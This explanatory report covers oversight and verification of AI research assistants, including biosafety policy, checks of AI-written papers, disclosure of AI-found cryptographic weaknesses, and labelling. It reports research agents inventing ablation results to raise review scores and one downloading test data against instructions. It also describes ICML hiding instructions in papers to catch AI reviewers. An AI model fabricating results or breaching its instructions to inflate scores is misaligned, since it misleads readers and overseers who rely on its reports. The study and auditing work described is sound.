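American policy is stricter, but only for a narrow area of biology. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) replaces the earlier policies on dual-use research. It bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of the ways the policy lists and could have serious consequences for society. If a project only might do this, the government can fund it after an independent review finds that it falls outside the ban.

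Several people have to check a proposal before that happens:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | Attest in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Institution's designated contact | Certify that the application is accurate and truthful |
| Institution's review group, with at least five experts | Assess risks and benefits with the researcher, and check the safety plan at least once a year |
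| Independent national review body | Advise the funder, within 90 days where practicable |

Researchers or institutions that commit violations can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The national body may also audit up to 25% of the attestations that report no concern. Even at 25%, a false attestation has a 75% chance of escaping a random audit. A researcher who filed four would have about a 32% chance of escaping every time ($0.75^4 \approx 0.32$), if the audits were independent. So the audits meaningfully deter frequent applicants, but oversight still depends heavily on researchers' honesty and understanding.

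Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review groups. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous research remains in force until agencies have issued guidance and the review process is in place.

If the wheat project had federal funding, the switch of strain could trigger the policy, because the new bacterium can cause disease and making such an organism more stable is one of the listed outcomes. The scientist would then have to halt the work, assess the risks with her institution's review group and inform the funder. Researchers must evaluate their projects continuously, so an honest attestation at the start would not be enough. In effect, the policy requires her to know what her assistant is doing, although it has no specific rules for agents that run experiments.

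Now suppose the assistant only designs the altered bacterium on a computer and saves the design. If no country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved, the exception for purely computational work would cover the design, and the policy would apply only once a proposal included plans to make the organism.

There are good reasons to draw the line there. A design can't infect anyone, and scientists use similar models to develop vaccines and drugs. A ban on hazardous designs could be hard to enforce without inspecting a lot of harmless computing. It would also conflict with the administration's efforts to promote AI in science. Nextgov reports that biotechnology is a priority of the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme launched in November 2025.

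AI research assistants make the line harder to defend, because they can produce many designs with little effort and most will never appear in a funding application. The review process covers the submitted proposal, but the rejected designs may stay on a shared drive, and someone else could later take one to a privately funded laboratory. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight but doesn't compel them, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The government also recognises that information can itself be a hazard and tells researchers to consider informational risks, but the policy doesn't prohibit computational work on those grounds.

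The attestation also assumes that the researcher understands the proposal, but someone signing an AI-written plan may have read only a summary of the methods. An AI assistant might even write the safety assessment. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, an article on applications to ethics and biosafety committees, warns that AI could misclassify how virulent or toxic a biological agent is. A reviewer with the right expertise might notice the error. The national body will include experts in microbiology, biosecurity, cybersecurity and other listed fields. AI is not listed, but the body can add other relevant areas.

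How much the gap matters depends on who gets the design. A beginner may gain little from it, since almost everyone in the Active Site trial failed to complete the laboratory work. It could help a trained team with equipment and private money far more, and the funding rules constrain such teams least. A narrower option would be to leave ordinary modelling alone but require an independent review before anyone shares or tries to make a specific design with one of the listed dangerous properties. The planned White House group on AI in biology could consider such a rule, although its stated task is only to monitor developments.

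## Checking proposals, code and results before release

An overseer with the power to stop a project still has to find out whether its results are right. This is the job of verification, which means checking that a proposal, program or claim is correct and supported by its evidence. Suppose an AI research assistant proposes a new way to train an image classifier, writes the code and drafts a paper reporting that accuracy rose from 70% to 74%. Before anyone releases the paper, an expert should ask:

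- Is the idea new, and could it work?
- Does the code carry out the method that the paper describes?
- Do the logs contain a run that scored 74%?
- Do the cited papers support the sentences that cite them?

The expert needs the code to answer the second question and the logs to answer the third, and a journal reviewer often has neither. These checks can catch honest errors and some fraud, but they do little to prevent other misuse, because a sound plan for something dangerous would pass all of them.

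### Ideas that look better on paper

Even experts have trouble judging an idea before anyone has tried it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to word instructions to language models. The team matched the topics, gave both sides the same template, and had a language model rewrite every proposal in one style so that the prose would not reveal the author. 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

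The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers', by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated the agent's ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real. Someone funding proposals for their originality would have had good reason to choose the agent's.

The same three researchers then tested whether those ratings held up. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who carried them out. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the proposal and the finished project, on a scale from 1 to 10:

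| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The agent's ideas scored higher than the human ideas for effectiveness when judged as proposals (6.00 against 4.83), but not when judged as finished projects (4.13 against 4.78). The second difference is too small to show that the human ideas were better. However, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

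Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. That applies to human ideas too, so it does not explain why the AI ideas fell further. The way the agent chose its ideas may have contributed, because picking the best-looking few from a large pool favours ideas that look better than they are. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic. Removing duplicates left about 200, and a language model then picked the best of these by comparing their descriptions. Each researcher wrote just one idea.

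Both studies relied on a 2024 model and one kind of research, so the size of the drop may differ in current systems. But any assistant that generates many proposals and shows its user only the most impressive ones is likely to have the same problem.

An expert can still learn a lot from a proposal alone, such as whether the equipment exists, whether the comparison is fair and whether someone has already done the work. Judging novelty also requires a proper search. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that ideas from language models cluster around fewer patterns than those in human papers. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time might therefore admire an idea that the same model has suggested to many other people.

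A small trial can usually show whether an idea works, and in machine learning, software can run that trial. The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* implements its own ideas, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. Within ten rounds it found training methods that clearly beat standard ones. When the developers instead trained the model on the results, it settled on simple, unambitious ideas, which raised the average quality but not the quality of the best ideas. Testing ideas in a wet lab is more expensive, and for a hazardous proposal the trial itself may be the dangerous step.

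### Matching the paper to the code, logs and sources

Once the experiments are finished, much of verification consists of comparing documents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, use the term "claim drift" for a mismatch between a claim and the source, code or experiment behind it. In one run of Sakana AI's system, for example, the proposal was to add a component to an existing model, but the code replaced the whole model, so the score was real but came from a different experiment than the one proposed.

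The team audited claims from its own system and three others on three research tasks. The published counts for the other three systems add up to 344 checks. The team confirmed a mismatch in 14 and could not reach a verdict in 172, or half. Its own system, which keeps more complete records, had three mismatches and 26 undecided checks out of 362. Developers who test their own system against rivals tend to get flattering results, so the ranking deserves some caution. The undecided half is still worrying, because an expert would have had too little information to check those claims.

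AI can help compare a paper with its code. *SciCoQA* (2026) tested whether models notice differences between the two, using 129 known discrepancies from 20 papers. GPT-5 had a precision (the share of reported problems that are real) of 88.0% and a recall (the share of real problems that the model reports) of 51.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% and 41.1%. A warning from either model was usually right, but the absence of a warning was weak evidence that the code matched the paper, since each model missed around half the discrepancies. The true recall may be lower still, because the list of known discrepancies came partly from the models' own findings and would lack any that they all missed.

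A database search can expose a fabricated reference, but someone has to read a real source to check whether it supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal texts with altered citations. The models caught nearly all the easy errors. When the citation named the right court case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the errors in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. Citations in scientific papers may be even harder to check in one respect, because they usually refer to a whole article without giving a page.

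### Experiments that nobody ran

Comparing a paper with its logs matters most when the system has invented a result. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works like a new research student. People give it a published paper and its code, and it looks for a weakness, tries changes until one beats the original, and writes up the result.

During development, when an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies (tests with one component removed), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data was not enough to stop this. Giving it complete, well-organised results helped more, but at least two of the three papers the team released still described minor experiments that nobody had run.

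These invented numbers and claims were in the supporting analysis, where readers are less likely to look, and the headline results were real. Review scores did not reflect the problem. For one of the starting papers, the system produced drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the team found more invented numbers and claims in them than in the draft it chose, which scored 6. Releasing the highest-scoring draft would have meant releasing a worse paper.

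Some false results match the logs because the program really did produce them. One of the system's tasks was to distinguish images of known categories from all other images. Test programs in this field conventionally feed in images in batches that each contain only one of the two kinds. The system adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch, which gave it information that a mixed stream of images would not provide. Miyai and colleagues say a specialist would spot the mistake immediately. A general programmer might not, because the code ran correctly and the score in the paper matched the log.

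The system also cited real papers in the wrong context. It had read only their abstracts, which often leave out the details needed to tell whether a paper supports a particular sentence.

### How often automated reviewers accept weak papers

An automated reviewer that is given only the manuscript cannot detect that an experiment never took place. It also makes different mistakes from human reviewers, even on ordinary papers. Yamada and colleagues tested theirs on conference papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted. They report the reverse for human reviewers, who accepted 17% of the rejected papers and rejected 52% of the accepted ones. Both therefore have about the same balanced accuracy, 66%, although the automated reviewer is far more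 lenient.

Leniency is costly when most submissions are weak. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive and 100 are good. The automated reviewer accepts 83 of the good papers and 468 of the weak ones, while human reviewers accept 48 and 153:

$$\frac{83}{83+468} \approx 15\% \qquad \frac{48}{48+153} \approx 24\%$$

Choosing papers at random would give 10%, so neither kind of review does well here, but a paper that people accepted is considerably more likely to be good.

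The share of good papers in this calculation is invented. The conference had accepted about 44% of the 2025 sample, and with that share the two results would be 56% and 69%. The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same when the mix of papers changes, and that a conference's decision shows whether a paper is good. The second assumption is doubtful because the human figures reflect disagreement between two committees, so many of the "errors" concern borderline work. The automated reviewer's 52% has a margin of error of ten percentage points, which puts its result for the 1,000 papers between 13% and 18%.

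The automated reviewer rarely rejects good work, which suggests using it to screen papers before human review. If people read only the 551 papers it accepted, and their errors were independent of its errors, they would accept about 40 good papers and 80 weak ones. A third of the papers they accepted would be good, and they would have read 45% fewer papers. However, the two stages together would reject 60 of the 100 good papers. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a fluent paper with a hidden flaw can fool both people and the automated reviewer.

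### Finding specific errors

A list of suspected errors is more useful than a score, because a person can check each one. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged each error, and each was serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a person would have had to read about 15 false alarms for each real one. Models also rarely found the same errors when they read a paper again.

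The newest scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of 29 errors (55.2%) in a single reading, while Google's tool, which uses the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments and assigns more computing to the difficult ones. Separate agents check each segment with the whole paper as context. Another agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch references to nonexistent papers or theorems.

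The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress because the two tests differ. Google used only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers, whereas the original benchmark also includes duplicated images and inconsistent data. Google also graded more generously, accepting any description logically equivalent to the known error. Comparing 55.2% with 89.7% is fairer because both figures come from the same papers and grading. Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test.

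Their trials at two computer science conferences give some idea of how common false alarms are. Authors received reports on more than 4,700 submissions before the deadline, and 857 answered a survey. Over 90% found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said all or most of it was factually grounded. At the second conference, a machine-learning meeting, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory, and 31% ran new experiments because of it. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Still, authors know their papers well enough to dismiss false alarms quickly, so checking before submission seems a good use for a tool that is often wrong.

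A high score on SPOT would not show that a tool could catch the fabrications in the Jr. AI Scientist papers. Son and colleagues excluded from SPOT any errors that a reader could detect only with outside material, such as data or code, and an invented ablation study can be consistent with the rest of the manuscript.

### Giving reviewers the records

An AI auditor has a better chance of finding problems when it has access to the full records. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every action, program version and result as it works. A separate audit agent can search these records, answer a scientist's questions about them and rerun an analysis.

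The team tested the audit agent with eight reviewers. Each had an hour to find errors in a paper that the system had written and the team had deliberately corrupted. Four reviewers had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the audit agent and the saved records. Reviewers with the agent and records reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched an inserted error, while those without them reported 21, of which one matched.

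The difference is large, but the trial was so small that one unusually good reviewer among four could change an average a lot. The second group had both the records and an AI system to search them, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The planted errors also contradicted the code or the records, and the audit agent is best at finding errors of that kind. The other 19 problems that the second group reported may have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted.

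Another test measured how much the records help an auditor. The team took 50 claims from one of the system's reports and falsified 25. It scored auditors by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only if the auditor finds every false claim without flagging a true one. An auditor using the model GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with the report alone. Luo and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from adding logs and code with an older model.

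The audit agent also caught a real problem in a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, where the system had downloaded the test data against its instructions. The agent traced the download to a particular round, and the team restored the version saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and repeated the work. If the system had kept only a final report, the inflated score might have looked like a success.

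### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a program can do much of the checking with near certainty. The proof assistant Lean checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, and nobody has to check the steps by hand. This can save a referee months of work on a long proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 719 manuscripts in 372 groups, one for each problem. About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that a sign error caused the three withdrawals. Lean would reject a proof that depended on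 such an error.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. A person or an AI system has to translate one into the other. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) collects examples of how this goes wrong, drawing on work by Bastounis and colleagues. In a Lean version of a proof about fluid flow, an estimate used $m+5$ derivatives where the original had $m+4$. In another case, the word "odd" became "prime", and Lean still accepted the statement as well formed. Lean also gives the value 0 to some expressions that a mathematician would call undefined, so a theorem about an object that doesn't exist can look meaningful.

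Better software will reduce such mistakes, but it can't eliminate them. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. Sometimes the original sentence has more than one meaning, and only its author knows which one was intended. Eigner and colleagues tried their own checking system on this claim:

> The largest value of $f(x) = xe^{-x}$ on $[0, \infty)$ is 0.37.

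The exact maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The system tested both readings, and Lean proved the first and refuted the second. The tools could not determine which claim the paper was making, so someone still had to decide.

Eigner and colleagues propose that a person should make decisions at four points:

| Point | When | What the person decides |
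|---|---|---|
| H1 | Before the tools run | What the claims are, what would count as success, and how to read any wording that matters |
| H2 | After the tools have run | Whether the system read each ambiguous claim as the author meant it |
| H3 | After an audit that compares each check with its claim | Whether to try again, accept a mismatch with a label, openly change the claim, or stop |
| H4 | At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, what to correct in the paper, and how to record who made the borderline decisions |

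For OpenAI's manuscripts, the first point has largely passed, because the company has already chosen the problems and published the claims. The most useful step now is the comparison at the third point. A mathematician would write out the original problem, including its assumptions, and then check whether the formal statement and its definitions match it. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this for the manuscripts with Lean proofs. The comparison requires an expert in each field but takes far less work than reading the proofs. The remaining 58% of results have not been formalized, so checking them does require reading the proofs, and OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

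The same division of work applies outside mathematics, with weaker guarantees. A statistics program can confirm that a test gives $p = 0.03$ on a dataset, but it can't detect whether the paper specified a different test or whether someone first removed ten patients from the data. Eigner and colleagues have built a version for statistics in which two independent programs must reproduce each number, but they have not evaluated it. They have demonstrated their mathematical version on only two claims, without the audit. They have not measured how many errors the four decision points catch or how much expert time they take.

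### Whether experts can keep pace

An obvious objection to these checks is that experts don't have time to do them. Kong and colleagues describe a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about 74 a week. If a careful check took eight hours per paper, checking this output would require 15 full-time experts. Human reviewers were already under strain. By Google's count, submissions to ICLR rose from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,809 in 2026, and those to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, doubled to 24,371.

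You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a simple model of what happens when claims outnumber checks. Reviewers properly verify a share $q$ of the papers and judge the rest by appearance. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2\, r}}$$

$r$ is the random error in judging by appearance relative to the real variation in quality. If reviewers check everything, $q$ is 1 and the scores match the true values perfectly. If the number of papers then quadruples and the capacity to check them stays the same, $q$ falls to 0.25. The correlation between scores and true values then drops to 0.80 with $r = 1$ and to 0.55 with $r = 4$. The model is not based on data, and real checks are never perfect. But it helps explain why You and colleagues object to training AI to imitate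 reviewers' scores, which produces more judgements without more checking. They also show that when checks are rare, authors gain more from making a paper look good than from making it right.

Tools that gather evidence could raise the number of real checks. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits a paper into separate claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations and the code. When it runs the code, it counts the result only if the dataset, measure and model match those named in the claim. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers using its reports found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 when working alone, and spent 74.1% less time. At that rate, a four-hour review would take about an hour. This would nearly offset the fourfold increase in the example, provided that reviewers stayed as careful with four times as many papers to read.

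The system still makes mistakes that a hurried reviewer could pass on. In a larger test on 300 papers, it marked 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported. The best general-purpose coding agent in the comparison did so for 15.3%. It also missed nearly a quarter of the known problems.

Experts can also save time by checking some claims more closely than others. Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with ambiguous wording, claims on which different tools disagree, and claims whose formal version only partly matches the original. Claims that several different kinds of tool have proved would get less attention. But the tools may all have received the same misreading of a claim, in which case they would agree and the claim would look safe. In Eigner and colleagues' own system, one AI model writes the input for all the tools.

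A random sample of the claims that look safe would help to catch such errors. Suppose 5% of the papers in a large batch have a serious flaw that the tools missed. An expert who checked 60 papers at random would have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one flawed paper:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

Checking a sample would not identify flawed papers outside it, and the expert might miss the flaw even in a paper they checked. But checking 60 papers is feasible, unlike checking 700, and finding one serious flaw would give the developer a reason to hold back the rest of the batch until someone found the cause.

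## Deciding what to publish and how to label it

A result can pass every check and still be unsafe to publish. A correct method for making a pathogen more dangerous is a bigger hazard than a wrong one, because it would work. Other results are safe but mislead readers about whether a person or an AI produced them. Anyone releasing AI-assisted work therefore has to decide how much of it to release and what to tell readers about how it was made. These decisions are separate, since an accurately labeled paper could still help an attacker.

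### Four ways to release a result

In a full release, researchers publish everything, including code and data. Anyone can check the work and build on it, including people who mean harm.

Delaying release gives people at risk time to protect themselves. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix is available.

Researchers can also publish a result without the sensitive detail, as Urbina and Ekins did with their toxic molecules. Readers get the warning but can't verify much of it.

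Restricted sharing means giving the full result only to selected recipients, such as a government agency or a few specialists. They can check it, but everyone else has to trust their competence and honesty.

The choice depends mainly on how much harm the result could do, how quickly defenders could respond and how soon somebody else would find the same thing.

### Two sets of cryptographic findings

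Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a method that protects much of the internet, would fail if someone could rapidly factor very large numbers. A big enough quantum computer could do this, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other problems. In late 2026, AI companies disclosed weaknesses in both older and newer cryptography and released the two sets of findings in very different ways.

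Anthropic published the findings on newer cryptography. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, Anthropic shared the results with several of them on November 16 and published on November 30. The main result is a way for a quantum computer to attack lattices with a certain algebraic structure. If each structured component has size $n$ and the number of components stays fixed, the running time grows as

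$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring constants, doubling $n$ from 256 to 512 raises $n^{\log_2 n}$ from $2^{64}$ to $2^{81}$, but raises $2^n$ from $2^{256}$ to $2^{512}$. But the constants matter enormously. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the NIST standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, much worse than the best earlier attacks. The stronger versions of the standards also add components while keeping $n$ at 256, so the new growth rate does not apply directly to them.

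The case for full release was strong because the attack was useless in practice and others could examine it. The two-week head start let the cryptographers publish their assessment on the same day as the results. Three days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. However, the outside group expected the attack to improve and recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support.

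Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the other findings. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery dates. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

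This approach combined restricted sharing with a public warning that left out the sensitive details. Three days before the companies' statement, US agencies had announced that AI firms' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's secrets, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected systems.

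Because the detail was missing, people speculated online that RSA was completely broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. But the warning also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to stronger encryption without knowing the details. They could do this because the remedy is the same whichever older system is weak. An organisation with a small budget, however, can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

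Secrecy also protects people only until somebody else finds the weakness. Suppose rediscovery is equally likely at any moment and takes $M$ years on average. The chance that a secret lasts $t$ years is then

$$P = e^{-t/M}$$

If $M$ is one year, a secret has about a 61% chance of lasting six months, but only a 2% chance of lasting four years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so secrecy could well protect them. It would give much less protection to federal agencies that wait for a 2030 deadline to move their most valuable systems. Nobody knows the value of $M$. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that $M$ is short, although they may have found different weaknesses.

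Even if a secret lasts until networks replace their encryption, the new encryption won't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

### Withholding a discovery or stopping the research

The Trump administration reportedly went beyond controlling disclosure and asked the companies to pause the work itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, attributes the request partly to intelligence officials' fear that China could steal the work, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

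The joint statement does not announce a pause. The companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. Several news organisations have reported a pause, but the evidence for it consists of anonymous accounts, because the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not answer Reuters' questions.

Reuters' sources also describe proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

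According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A reasonable argument for a pause is that a finished attack would be worth stealing, and a company that never develops one can't lose it to a spy. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the government is right to decide how such work is conducted and who sees it.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when people need time to protect a system already in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would give them less reason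 to trust it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though that doesn't make her argument wrong.

One of Reuters' sources says the delay at Anthropic is nearly two months and cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of that lead in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

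Goldwasser's argument is convincing for cryptography because replacements for the older systems already exist, so someone who discovers a weakness can tell defenders to switch. A design for a more dangerous virus comes with no such remedy. Developing a vaccine might take far longer than the virus would take to spread, so it may be safer not to produce the design, even if a rival might eventually do so.

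Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in support of continued testing, but they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Unless the companies exempt outside cryptographers, those safeguards could prevent some of the testing she values. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Records of failed attacks would help others decide which systems to trust. Companies would need to publish them with some care, because a list of every system that resisted attack could reveal which ones were broken.

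### The workshop experiment

Most AI-generated papers pose little danger, and the harder question is what readers should know about their origin. This question arose when The AI Scientist tested whether a machine-written paper could pass peer review.

Yamada and colleagues first obtained approval from the University of British Columbia's institutional review board, which examines the ethics of research involving people, in this case the reviewers who would spend time on papers that no person had written. The team also had permission from the leaders of ICLR 2025 and the organisers of the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which covers informative failures in deep learning.

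The team gave the system the workshop's broad theme, and the system produced the ideas, code, experiments and text. People did not edit any of it, but at each stage they picked the most promising outputs to continue. They chose three manuscripts that fitted the theme, had code that ran and implemented the idea, and were correctly formatted. They submitted these only to the workshop. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

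The manuscript that passed received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. That was above the average needed for acceptance, and Sakana AI says it scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. The organisers said they would most likely have accepted it, but the team had decided in advance to withdraw every submission. It did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosure.

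The plan protected the scientific record, and the organisers' consent makes the experiment very different from secretly submitting fake papers to a conference. But the experiment also shows how hard it would be to write an accurate label. "Fully AI-generated" is true of the text, although people chose which ideas and drafts to keep. Readers would also need to know how many drafts they discarded, since three papers chosen from ten would be better evidence of the system's ability than three chosen from a thousand.

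### Rules for papers and proposals

Publishers and funders mostly allow researchers to use AI, but they differ on what researchers must disclose. Their rules also change often, and the big machine-learning conferences revise theirs every year.

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, adopted its policy in January 2023. Authors must report significant use of AI text generators in line with the norms of their field, and they can't list an AI system as an author. Everyone named on the paper is fully responsible for its contents. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, after AI had made them easy to produce in bulk.

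For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and warned that it could reject papers for breaking the rule. NeurIPS had a narrower rule in 2025, which required authors to describe a language model if it was an important, original or unusual part of their method, but not if they only used it for editing.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has told authors since 2023 to disclose AI assistance when they submit a paper. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with analysis or figures in the methods section. The committee also rules out AI authors, because software can't take responsibility for accuracy. It requires human authors to have contributed substantially to the work, so a paper like the one in the workshop experiment might have no eligible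 author.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is stricter about proposals. Since September 2025, it has not considered an application to be the applicant's original work if AI substantially developed the whole application or any section of it. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, after finding one who submitted more than 40 in a single round. In a December 2023 notice, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) instead encouraged applicants to state how they had used AI. An applicant who discloses that AI drafted the research plan may therefore satisfy the NSF but be ineligible at the NIH.

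These rules, like the European Commission's guidelines, deal with honesty and responsibility. None of them would stop the release of a hazardous result, so a journal needs a separate review for danger.

### What labels and watermarks can show

A label is only as reliable as the author who writes it, but it can still be useful if it is specific. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model corrected the grammar or that it invented the hypothesis. Readers would learn more from a short account of who chose the question, who wrote and ran the code, how many attempts the authors discarded, and who checked the results.

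A watermark does not depend on the author's word. In one common design, software secretly divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups before each choice and nudges the model towards one of them, the "green" group. A person writing without AI would choose green tokens about half the time. If a passage has $T$ tokens and $g$ of them are green, the detector calculates

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

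With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is about 4.2, and ordinary writing would score that high by chance only about once in 90,000 passages. If an honest author keeps half of the AI's text and rewrites the rest, the expected number of green tokens falls to 115 and $z$ to about 2.1, which ordinary writing would reach by chance about once in 60 passages. A journal that treated a $z$ of 2.1 as proof of AI use would wrongly flag about 170 of every 10,000 papers written without AI.

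A strong watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular model produced much of the wording. Its absence proves little, because the author may have edited heavily or used a model without a watermark. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the experiments took place or who had the idea. For example, a researcher who did all the science but had a model write it up would produce a watermarked paper, while one who thoroughly reworded a model's entire proposal would not.

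ICML's organisers used a different kind of mark in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out for review, so that an AI system reading the file would include certain phrases in its report. They then rejected about 500 papers whose authors had agreed to review other submissions without AI but used it anyway. The phrases were strong evidence because people were very unlikely to write them by chance, but the method could catch only reviewers who gave the file to a model that followed the hidden instructions.

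### The disputed enzyme

Disputes over credit often concern events that happened before anyone started writing the paper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October.

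CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company had suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

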